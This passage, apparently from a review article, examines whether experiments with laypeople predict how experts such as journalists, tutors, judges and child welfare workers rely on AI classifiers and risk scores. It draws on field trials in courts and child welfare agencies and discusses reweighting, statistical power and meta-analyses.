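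Even if they accepted all of the AI's correct ratings, crowdworkers must have caught at least 28% of its errors to reach 82%, and journalists at least 56% to reach 89%.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance but not the journalists'. For each display, they compared the two groups' accuracy. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02), but not with the rating alone (p = 0.06) or with written explanations (p = 0.32).

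The sizes of these differences are more useful than the p-values. With the group sizes in the main text, the reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen journalist would outscore a randomly chosen crowdworker about 74% of the time with the rating alone, 67% with highlights and 59% with written explanations, counting ties as half. The gap shrinks when crowdworkers get explanations. But by these figures the difference with the rating alone should be the most significant, and a table in the appendix lists different group sizes, so at least some of the reported numbers must be wrong.

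### What 27 journalists can establish

Without AI assistance, the journalists were 15 points more accurate than the crowdworkers, a far larger difference than chance would explain. They also shifted their ratings less towards the AI's when the AI was wrong.

The study can't show that explanations are useless to journalists, because only seven to ten of them used each display and each judged eight articles. The margin of error on the difference between two displays is about 11 points, and journalists could have improved by only 12 points before reaching 100%. The journalists also came from media outlets that worked with the research institute, so they may not be typical of the profession.

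Journalists and crowdworkers both rated the AI as more useful when it came with explanations, and both reported more trust in it in the final questionnaire. Both groups followed the AI less when it was wrong, but not consistently, so both became less accurate after seeing its answer on the two articles with wrong ratings.

Participants' ratings of their own skill did not distinguish journalists from crowdworkers. Schmitt and colleagues write that journalists had significantly higher media literacy, but their appendix gives average self-ratings of 5.67 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers who rated themselves highly were no more accurate without the AI than other crowdworkers. Researchers therefore can't replace journalists by selecting laypeople who say they are good at spotting false news.

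### When the screen contains what people need

Together, the two projects suggest that results from lay participants are more likely to hold for experts when the screen contains everything people need to check the model. In the board inspection task, a reference image supplied most of that information, and the heat map had similar effects on both groups. Checking the articles often required outside knowledge, and the AI helped crowdworkers much more than journalists. Crowdworkers came closest to the journalists' accuracy when written explanations supplied some of the missing facts.

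The explanations were meant to justify the AI's rating, and Schmitt and colleagues report that the written ones led to overreliance, especially among crowdworkers. A picture of a faultless board, by contrast, is the same whether the model is right or wrong, so it can expose an error that a persuasive explanation would hide. The screen must therefore include evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

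That evidence must also be enough to settle the question. People shown the standard images of Kannada numerals still missed most of the wrong labels, and laypeople given a checklist of warning signs in the mole task remained vulnerable to wrong labels.

Two projects provide only weak support for this condition. They differ in the kind of model, the explanations and the time available, and the condition is an interpretation of their results that neither team set out to test. An experiment could test it by removing the reference image for half of the participants in each group. Factory workers know the boards and might manage without the image, so if the condition is right, the heat map's effect on the catch rate should shrink more among crowdworkers than among factory workers.

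Where the condition does hold, crowdworkers have practical advantages. The factory had no more than 56 workers available in a shift, while 861 crowdworkers started the study within three days. The larger pool allowed Senoner and colleagues to include a group without AI, which the factory experiment lacked. However, crowdworkers' scores varied about twice as much as factory workers', so it took about four crowdworkers to match the precision of one factory worker.

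### Tutors who followed the AI less

A later experiment is a partial counterexample. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Good praise is specific and credits effort instead of talent. Everyone first studied guidelines and examples, and the praise was on the screen, so the task seems to need little other knowledge.

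Each participant judged 20 responses with each of five displays. One had no AI, and the others showed a label from the language model GPT-4, either alone or with highlights, written reasons or both. The researchers selected the responses so that the label was right 80% of the time. The rates without AI in this table show how often people were right on the kinds of responses that GPT-4 got right or wrong.

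| | Tutors: acceptance rate | Tutors: catch rate | Tutors: accuracy | Laypeople: acceptance rate | Laypeople: catch rate | Laypeople: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.9% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
| Label only | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |
| Label and highlights | 79.8% | 34.6% | 70.7% | 90.1% | 20.8% | 76.2% |
| Label and written reasons | 84.4% | 25.0% | 72.6% | 88.5% | 20.3% | 74.8% |
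| Label, highlights and reasons | 84.0% | 28.2% | 72.9% | 91.7% | 16.1% | 76.8% |

Laypeople and tutors were about equally accurate without the AI, but laypeople followed its label more often. When the label was right, it reduced laypeople's mistakes by about 40% and tutors' by only 18%, compared with having no AI. When it was wrong, laypeople gave 47% fewer right answers and tutors gave 30% fewer. Laypeople were more accurate overall with the AI because it was usually right.

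A lay experiment would thus have overestimated how often tutors follow the AI, even though both groups had the same information. Its findings about explanations would have applied better to tutors. Written reasons made both groups accept more right labels and catch fewer wrong ones. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, and all of them added about five seconds to each decision in both groups. Highlights, however, seem to have made laypeople follow the AI more while hardly affecting tutors, though the researchers report no test of that difference.

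The tutors were also unusual experts, since they did no better than laypeople when working alone and, at an average age of 22, were 17 years younger. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors overrode correct labels because of scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. If it was confidence, they resemble the self-rated financial experts who rejected good advice. Showing the evidence on screen can make up for missing knowledge, but some people will still be less willing than others to change their minds.

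## Risk scores in courts and child welfare offices

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and even the realistic test with fraud analysts was not part of live operations. Courts and child welfare offices have used risk scores on real cases for years. Researchers can therefore compare how laypeople use a score in an experiment to how judges and social workers use one at work. The comparison is indirect, because none of the field studies had a lay group doing the same task.

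### Crowdworkers and pretrial risk

After an arrest in the United States, a court decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how laypeople use a risk score for this purpose. They built a model from the records of 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom were arrested again or missed a court date. The model predicted these outcomes from age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. It scored a defendant who had either outcome higher than one who had neither about 67% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy of the tools that courts use.

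The experiment included 554 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk from 0% to 100%. The profiles gave the model's five features plus race and gender, and some participants also saw the model's score. Pay depended on accuracy, measured as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so an estimate of 50% always scored 0.75.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
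|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate (50% threshold) | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The risk score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it was on the 25 cases they judged. This is unsurprising, because the profiles contained almost nothing that the model had not already used. More confident participants were less accurate, and participants couldn't tell how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw.

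Green and Chen measured how far seeing a risk score moved people's estimates towards it, as a share of the gap between the score and the estimates of people who didn't see it. If people without the score estimate 30%, the score is 50%, and people with it estimate 42%, they have moved 12 of the 20 points, so the score's influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61. When the score was higher than the estimates people made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence did not differ by race.

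Participants estimated a higher risk than the score indicated in 30.0% of cases with Black defendants and 22.0% with white defendants. In a regression, the defendant's race did not explain these higher estimates, but prior arrests and convictions did. Participants seem to have counted a criminal record twice, once through the score and once in their own judgment, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

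The defendant's race had a small effect on the estimates themselves. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, seeing it raised their predicted risk by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants (p = 0.076). Seeing the score also improved accuracy by a similar proportion for both groups.

### One judge in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a real tool for the same decision. It scores an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, using age and nine facts about criminal history. A formula then recommends either a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, or cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of such a tool in court (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). In Dane County, Wisconsin,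 from 2017 to 2019, court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases. The percentages in this table come from the paper's counts.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
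| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, although it affected which defendants received it. The judge followed the recommendation more often both when it was for cash bail and when it was against, and these changes cancelled out. Seeing the PSA removed about a fifth of the disagreements between the judge's decisions and the recommendations. The crowdworkers moved their risk estimates about three fifths of the way towards the score, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since a judge can revise an estimate of risk without changing the decision.

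The judge also had information that the PSA did not use. Every file contained a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the arrestee's job, family and years in the community, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest.

Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. The share given cash bail fell from 27.3% to 26.3% among non-white arrestees and rose from 23.4% to 25.0% among white arrestees. The gap narrowed by about 2.7 points, but the margin of error was about 8 points, so the trial could have missed an effect like the one among crowdworkers. They also found some evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

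### Outcomes seen for only some decisions

Green and Chen could score every prediction because they used only defendants whom courts had released. A court can't score all its own decisions this way, because if a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Let Y = 1 if an arrestee would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and D = 1 if the judge sets cash bail. A judge can make two errors. Releasing someone who then commits a crime (Y = 1, D = 0) is visible. Setting unnecessary bail (Y = 0, D = 1) is not, but

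P(Y = 0, D = 1) = P(Y = 0) − P(Y = 0, D = 0).

Researchers can observe the last term, because it covers people who got signature bonds and committed no crime. P(Y = 0) is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same with and without the PSA, apart from chance, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. They can therefore estimate how much the PSA changed the judge's error rate, even though they can't calculate that rate in either group. The estimate also requires that the PSA affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, for example because arrestees don't know whether the judge saw it.

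The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works for new crimes:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |

The share of arrestees who were released and then committed crimes fell by 1.1 percentage points, and the share given unnecessary bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures. The margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and also found no significant change. The PSA may have raised or lowered the judge's accuracy by several points.

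No group in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the researchers could still calculate a range for how well it would have done. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, they could see how the arrestee behaved. In the 7% to 9% of cases where the judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, they allowed for every possibility, from none of these arrestees committing a crime to all of them doing so.

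Within these limits, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. For violent crime, it would also have led to significantly more errors overall. But in the laboratory, the score alone did better than people who used it.

This reversal does not prove that the judge predicted behaviour better, because the PSA's formula recommended cash bail more often, in about 36% of cases against the judge's 25%. A formula with a higher threshold would have made fewer unnecessary cash bail recommendations. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable only if one unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court appearance after release. For violent crime, the minimum ratio is 0.35.

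Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?* (2025) that the trial evaluated only one judge. The analyses also use interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues still used these data in the version that *PNAS* published in September 2025, although the county already had a summary of the final report (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, 2024).

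### Sentencing in Virginia and release in Kentucky

Evidence from other courts covers many more judges but lacks random assignment. Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores for sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Grimon and Mills describe it as one of several studies that measure effects at a score's cutoff. Defendants just above and just below a cutoff should be alike apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at that point is probably due to the tool. This comparison provides little evidence about defendants with scores far from the cutoff.

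Virginia's judges responded to the risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, Stevenson and Doleac reported in the 2019 version of their paper. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The state had wanted the tool to lower its prison population, but imprisonment had no net fall, according to the abstract for a lecture by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021).

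In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides prediction. A judge may, for instance, treat a young offender leniently even though youth raises the predicted risk. This would be an error in the crowdworkers' task, which rewarded only prediction, but it isn't necessarily one in sentencing.

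Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in pretrial decisions since 2011. Green and Chen cite a study which found that the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its earlier level.

Studies of Kentucky differ on whether risk scores affected racial disparities. The one that Green and Chen cite found no effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites another, by Albright, which found that the racial gap in incarceration grew. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides resemble the crowdworkers' tendency to estimate a higher risk than the score for Black defendants.

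As in the laboratory, people in all three places relied partly on the score, and at least one study again found unequal treatment by race. Dane County showed no detectable gain in accuracy like the one in the laboratory. The decline in use over time could hardly have appeared in the laboratory, because the median participant there finished in 12 minutes.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how professionals respond to wrong scores about real children, which nobody could ethically arrange as an experiment. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more,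 the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared cases in which workers had seen the same score but the correct scores differed. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated these cases at the same rate.

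Call workers did not simply follow the incorrect scores they were shown. Among calls displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others. These figures suggest that the workers had found families in need, although the officials who opened the cases may have considered the same family history as the call workers.

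Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. The rule on supervisors may partly explain this, since it made a high score harder to reject than a low one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

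The researchers could rule out that workers simply ignored the tool. Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%. Among these cases, the rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If that pattern is real, the displayed score can't have caused the whole rise directly, and the tool may have led workers to search the records more carefully. But there may also have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

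The fault's errors were also unusually easy to catch, because workers could still open the records from which the model should have drawn its inputs and find family history that was missing from the score. A score can also be wrong when every input is right, and the study doesn't show that workers would notice. Some records also changed after the call, for instance when the agency identified a different perpetrator. An investigation could add information that made the original score look too low, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault.

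Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports their findings that decisions based on the tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. The later paper interprets this less favourably, arguing that the tool has made decisions more complex and left call workers to correct its biases.

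Neither reading shows how the tool affected disparities, because workers who had the tool were compared with the tool alone, not with workers who lacked it. A smaller racial gap also doesn't show that the overrides were accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues did compare the periods before and after the tool's introduction, and found that investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

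### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child within two years.

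Hospital records solved much of the problem of missing outcomes, because they cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had planned the six measures in advance but not the index, and the p-value is close to the usual cutoff, so the result needs replication.

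The teams achieved this by investigating more children who were later found to be at risk of harm and fewer who were in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They investigated Black children with low scores less often than teams without the tool did, with no distinguishable increase in harm, though only about 4% of the children were Black.

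The score came mainly from families' past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, while social workers had both the history and the allegation. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have, which would be complementarity, but the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the score alone.

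The teams didn't follow high scores more often, so a researcher who used a conventional measure of reliance, such as agreement with the tool, would have missed this benefit and might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

### What differs at work besides expertise

The Colorado teams knew about the allegation, and the Dane County judge read a police officer's account. Crowdworkers who had and understood the same information might also have improved on a score. Expertise and access to information usually go together at work, so we can't tell from the field studies how much each contributes. The Allegheny workers had both the records and experience reading them without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would catch as many errors.

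Rules also determine when professionals can disagree with a score. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case. In Colorado, consulting the score was voluntary, and teams recorded doing so in at least 73% of decisions. In both places, the law required staff to investigate some allegations regardless of the score. Crowdworkers can freely reject any score, so studies of them may overestimate how often professionals override a tool that makes overriding difficult.

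Accountability could make people either less or more likely to follow a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions were less likely to follow automated advice uncritically. But if a child is later hurt, a social worker who closed the case despite a high score may expect more blame than one who followed the score.

Child welfare agencies investigate about as many families as they have staff for, so choosing one family means passing over another, whereas Green and Chen's participants could rate all 25 defendants as high risk. Time pressure can increase overreliance, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, and child welfare workers often have only minutes for each report.

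### Current use

Dane County kept the PSA after the trial. Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that, from January 2020, staff would print it for all eligible defendants in custody. WisPolitics' *Dane County* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the county won a place in a national programme that will help it review its pretrial system over 12 months. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey were also using the PSA statewide in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists Alabama, Colorado, Idaho and Illinois among the states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing.

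Child welfare agencies have been more divided. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive tools. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, but the Colorado county made its score available for all newly reported children when the trial ended.

Recent official evaluations mostly don't test whether professionals decide better with a score. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) tests how well scores predict behaviour. San Francisco was still using the PSA in 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) reports that 69.5% of clients of the city's pretrial service had no new arrest charges in 2025, a preliminary figure. It covers only people who entered the service, and it has no comparison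 group whose judges decided without a score.

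## Estimating expert results from a non-expert study

Few organisations can run a randomised trial in a courtroom or follow a child welfare office for years before adopting a classifier. Many have only an experiment with laypeople and want to know what it implies for their own staff. If expertise changes the effect of a display, the average effect among laypeople is the wrong estimate for experts. If the study recorded what each participant knew, its data may still support a better estimate.

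### Reweighting by knowledge

Lay participants don't all know equally little. Researchers can give everyone a short test of domain knowledge before the task, estimate the effect at each level of knowledge, and then average these effects using the mix of people who will actually use the tool:

effect among deployment users = sum over expertise levels of (effect at that level × share of users at that level).

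Suppose an explanation changes accuracy by +4 points among people with low knowledge, +1 in the middle and −2 among people with high knowledge.

| Invented example | Low | Middle | High | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the explanation | +4 | +1 | −2 | |
| Share of the lay sample | 70% | 25% | 5% | +2.95 |
| Share of the workplace | 5% | 25% | 70% | −0.95 |

The explanation helps the average participant and harms the average employee, although it has the same effect on any two people with the same knowledge. If the share of users with a middle level of knowledge stays at a quarter, the explanation does harm on average once more than about 54% of all users have a high level.

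The workplace estimate is much less certain than the lay one. In a sample of 400, only 20 people have high knowledge, and the workplace estimate depends mostly on them. Suppose half the participants at each knowledge level see the explanation, and accuracy within each level has a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error is then about 2 points for the lay average and about 6 for the workplace average, which could be anywhere from −7 to +5. For estimating the workplace average, the 400 laypeople are about as informative as 40 people recruited to match the workplace. A team that plans to reweight should screen applicants and enrol many more with high knowledge.

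If nobody in the study has high knowledge, the effect at that level is an unknown number x, and the workplace average is 0.45 + 0.70x. The explanation helps the workplace only if x is above about −0.64. Extending a straight line through the other two effects gives −2, which is correct here only because the invented numbers lie on a line. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how far an unknown quantity would have to move before the conclusion changed. Statisticians are still developing such methods for generalising results, as in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026).

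### When reweighting fails

Pearl and Bareinboim address the general problem, which they call transportability, in *External Validity* (2015). A causal effect is transportable if researchers can estimate it for a new population from experiments in the original population and observations in the new one. They begin with a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the populations may differ. Their procedure determines, before anyone collects data, whether the transfer is possible and what to measure in each population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives examples of diagrams that rule out a transfer.

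Reweighting suits the simplest diagram, in which the populations differ only in the distribution of a measured characteristic. The study must have measured the right moderators and included participants at every level found among real users, and its task and setting must be similar to those of real use.

Reweighting a lay sample to estimate expert results works only if experts and lay participants with the same score on the moderator respond to the display in the same way. Self-rated media literacy would have been a poor moderator in the fact-checking experiment. Journalists and crowdworkers rated themselves almost equally, so reweighting the crowdworkers to match the journalists' average rating would have left the estimated benefit of the AI at about 9 points. The journalists gained about 1 point.

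Adjusting for a poor measure can also create an error where none existed. One diagram in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) shows two populations with the same age distribution, but age relates differently to a second characteristic in each. Similarly, two groups might be equally knowledgeable but differ in how modestly they rate themselves. The lay result would then apply to experts without adjustment, and reweighting it by self-ratings would make it less accurate.

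Unaided accuracy is often a better choice, because it reflects what people can do and many experiments already record it. Researchers should measure it on separate cases, as Yu and colleagues did with radiologists. Confidence may also matter, as it did among the self-rated financial experts who rejected good advice. But grouping participants by three levels of knowledge and three of confidence would split the 20 people with high knowledge into three smaller groups.

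Including every level of knowledge in a study is hard because the test may not separate the highest levels. A ten-question quiz on skin disease might put a biology graduate and a dermatologist in the same top level. If they use a heat map differently, the graduate's results are a poor guide to the dermatologist's, and recruiting more laypeople would only add more graduates. Researchers can check for this by giving the test to some of the intended users. If most of them get full marks, the test can't distinguish them from well-informed laypeople.

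Even a perfect measure of expertise accounts only for differences between the people in a study and the experts who use the classifier at their jobs. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For a classifier, the treatment is the display, which may contain explanations written by researchers in the study and by a model in the workplace. The outcome may be accuracy in the study and money lost in the workplace. The context includes pay, time pressure and the rules for overriding a score.

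The model's accuracy can also differ between the study and the workplace. Suppose the study's model was right in 80% of cases, and the −2 points at the high level came from an acceptance rate 2 points higher and a catch rate 18 points lower. If the workplace model were right in 95% of cases and people behaved the same way, the effect would be +1 point. Researchers should therefore reweight the two rates separately and combine them using the workplace model's accuracy.

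Many ready-made tasks don't resemble real work closely enough to be useful for estimating expert results. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 text datasets that researchers use to study explanations. They judged 17 suitable for studying reliance and recommended only the four that also involved more than low risk and had no quality problems. In one of the unsuitable datasets, users check a health claim with the help of a professional fact-check of the same claim, which wouldn't be available when a new claim appeared.

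### A small check with experts

When the assumptions are doubtful, a team can test some experts directly. Suppose 30 experts each see four wrong predictions, which gives 120 decisions. If they catch half of the errors, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. This treats the decisions as unrelated, but one expert's four decisions tend to resemble each other, and so do different experts' decisions on the same case. The next table assumes that a fifth of the variation between decisions comes from differences between people and, in the last two rows, another fifth from differences between cases.

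| How the 120 decisions arise | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Unrelated decisions | ±9 points |
| 30 experts with four decisions each | ±11 points |
| The same, with everyone seeing the same four errors | ±24 points |
| The same, with 40 errors and three experts seeing each | ±13 points |

With only four errors, the result depends heavily on which four the researchers picked. Showing different errors to different experts nearly halves the margin without recruiting more experts. The ±11 in the second row applies only to those cases, but a hospital wants to know about errors it hasn't seen yet.

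A check of this size can measure how often experts catch errors, but it is too small to measure the effect of an explanation. If laypeople caught 15% of the errors and experts caught 50%, the difference would be clear. Measuring the effect of an explanation would mean showing it to half of the experts and comparing two sets of 60 decisions. The margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, even before allowing for the same people and cases appearing more than once. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 380 experts with four wrong predictions each.

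### Significant in one group and not in the other

Researchers often test an effect separately in novices and experts, find it significant only in novices, and wrongly conclude that expertise made the difference. Suppose an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 4 points with a standard error of 1.5 (p = 0.008), and experts' by 3 points with a standard error of 2.5 (p = 0.23). The estimated benefit is nearly the same in both groups, but it is less precise for experts because fewer of them took part.

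The right test divides the difference between the two effects by its own standard error:

z = (novice effect − expert effect) / √(novice standard error² + expert standard error²).

z = 1 / 2.92 = 0.34, and p = 0.73. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the data are compatible with either a much larger benefit for novices or a larger benefit for experts.

A small medical experiment shows how a conclusion can go beyond what was tested. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat broken forearms in children. Everyone used two simulated systems, both sometimes wrong. One recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons, while the other commented on answers that users proposed. The abstract suggests that only novices tended to over-rely on the second system.

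The researchers calculated how each person's performance on the cases with wrong advice differed between the systems. The average difference was 0.70 for students (SD 2.21) and −0.27 for physicians (SD 1.10). Based on these figures, neither group's change was significant (p ≈ 0.34 for students and 0.43 for physicians). The difference between the groups wasn't significant either (p = 0.211).

This result leaves open whether expertise made a difference. The estimated gap between the groups was 0.57 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 in that direction to 0.3 in the other. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 49 people in each group. De Vries and colleagues rejected their hypotheses and called the study underpowered, so the abstract is worded more strongly than their analysis supports. They also define the sign of the difference in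 opposite ways in the methods and under the results table, which leaves some doubt about which system the students did better with.

Detecting a difference between the effects on laypeople and experts takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size, even with equal numbers in each group. Recruiting more laypeople soon adds little precision. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, 400 laypeople and 30 experts give a margin of error of about 7.4 points on the difference between the two effects. With 4,000 laypeople, the margin would still be about 7.2 points.

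### What meta-analyses find about participant type

A meta-analysis can pool many expert samples that are too small to be informative alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the preprint of the meta-analysis of 370 effects described earlier, compared experiments by type of participant. The figures in this table are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means that people with AI did better than the baseline.

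| | Compared with the better of human and AI alone | Compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.23 (−0.51 to 0.04) | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.83) |
| Non-experts | −0.23 (−0.42 to −0.04) | 0.63 (0.49 to 0.76) |
| Crowdworkers | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.78) |
| Not crowdworkers | −0.14 (−0.38 to 0.10) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.80) |

Participant type had no significant effect on either measure. In the first column, the averages for experts and non-experts are identical. Only the interval for experts includes zero, but that does not show that only non-experts lose accuracy.

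The published version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, lists participant type among the "surprisingly insignificant moderators" and suggests that researchers pay it less attention. The evidence is too weak to support that suggestion. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the difference between experts and non-experts in the first column has a margin of error of about 0.33, which is larger than the average loss.

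The expert and non-expert samples may also come from different experiments, such as a hospital study and a study of hotel reviews, with different models and different difficulty. An effect of the task could then cancel out an effect of expertise. Expertise could also help in some tasks and hurt in others, since results varied widely between experiments. Almost 98% of the variation in the first column came from something other than sampling error.

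Skill could still be important despite this result, because in the same meta-analysis the success of the combination depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Being an expert doesn't guarantee being better than the model. The analysis also pooled overall performance, so it would not detect that a group rejected more of both wrong and right advice if the effects on performance cancelled out.

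As of 26 October 2026, the newer *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Unlike the earlier meta-analysis, it found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). It includes only studies of generative AI, such as language models, and excludes simple classifiers and simulated AI, so most experiments on decision-support classifiers would not qualify.

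Vaccaro and her co-authors call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for the number of moderators they tested. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger benefits. If studies of professionals and students tend to be smaller than studies of crowdworkers, the same effect could account for part of the gap.

Both meta-analyses consist mostly of experiments, which differ from work in ways unrelated to who takes part. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with better results than either human or AI alone when participants received such feedback, and with worse results when they did not. This is a comparison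 between studies too, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. If feedback has this effect, even a large study of experts that gave no feedback could underestimate how much explanations help in a workplace where people learn the outcomes of their decisions.

### Direction, size and ranking

A reader may want to use a non-expert study to estimate the direction (sign) of an effect among experts, its size, or the ranking of several displays. Egami and Hartman note that generalising only the sign of an effect requires weaker assumptions than generalising its size. Slough and Tyson (2025) also formally analyse agreement in sign in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*.

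The direction of an effect is easier to estimate than its size. Because the shares of users in the formula are never negative, an explanation that helps at every level of knowledge helps in any mix of those levels, so we can predict the direction without knowing the shares. In the example with +4, +1 and −2, the effects have different signs, so the direction depends on the mix. The heat map of circuit boards improved balanced accuracy by a similar amount among crowdworkers and factory workers. With news articles, the AI helped both experts and non-experts, but by different amounts.

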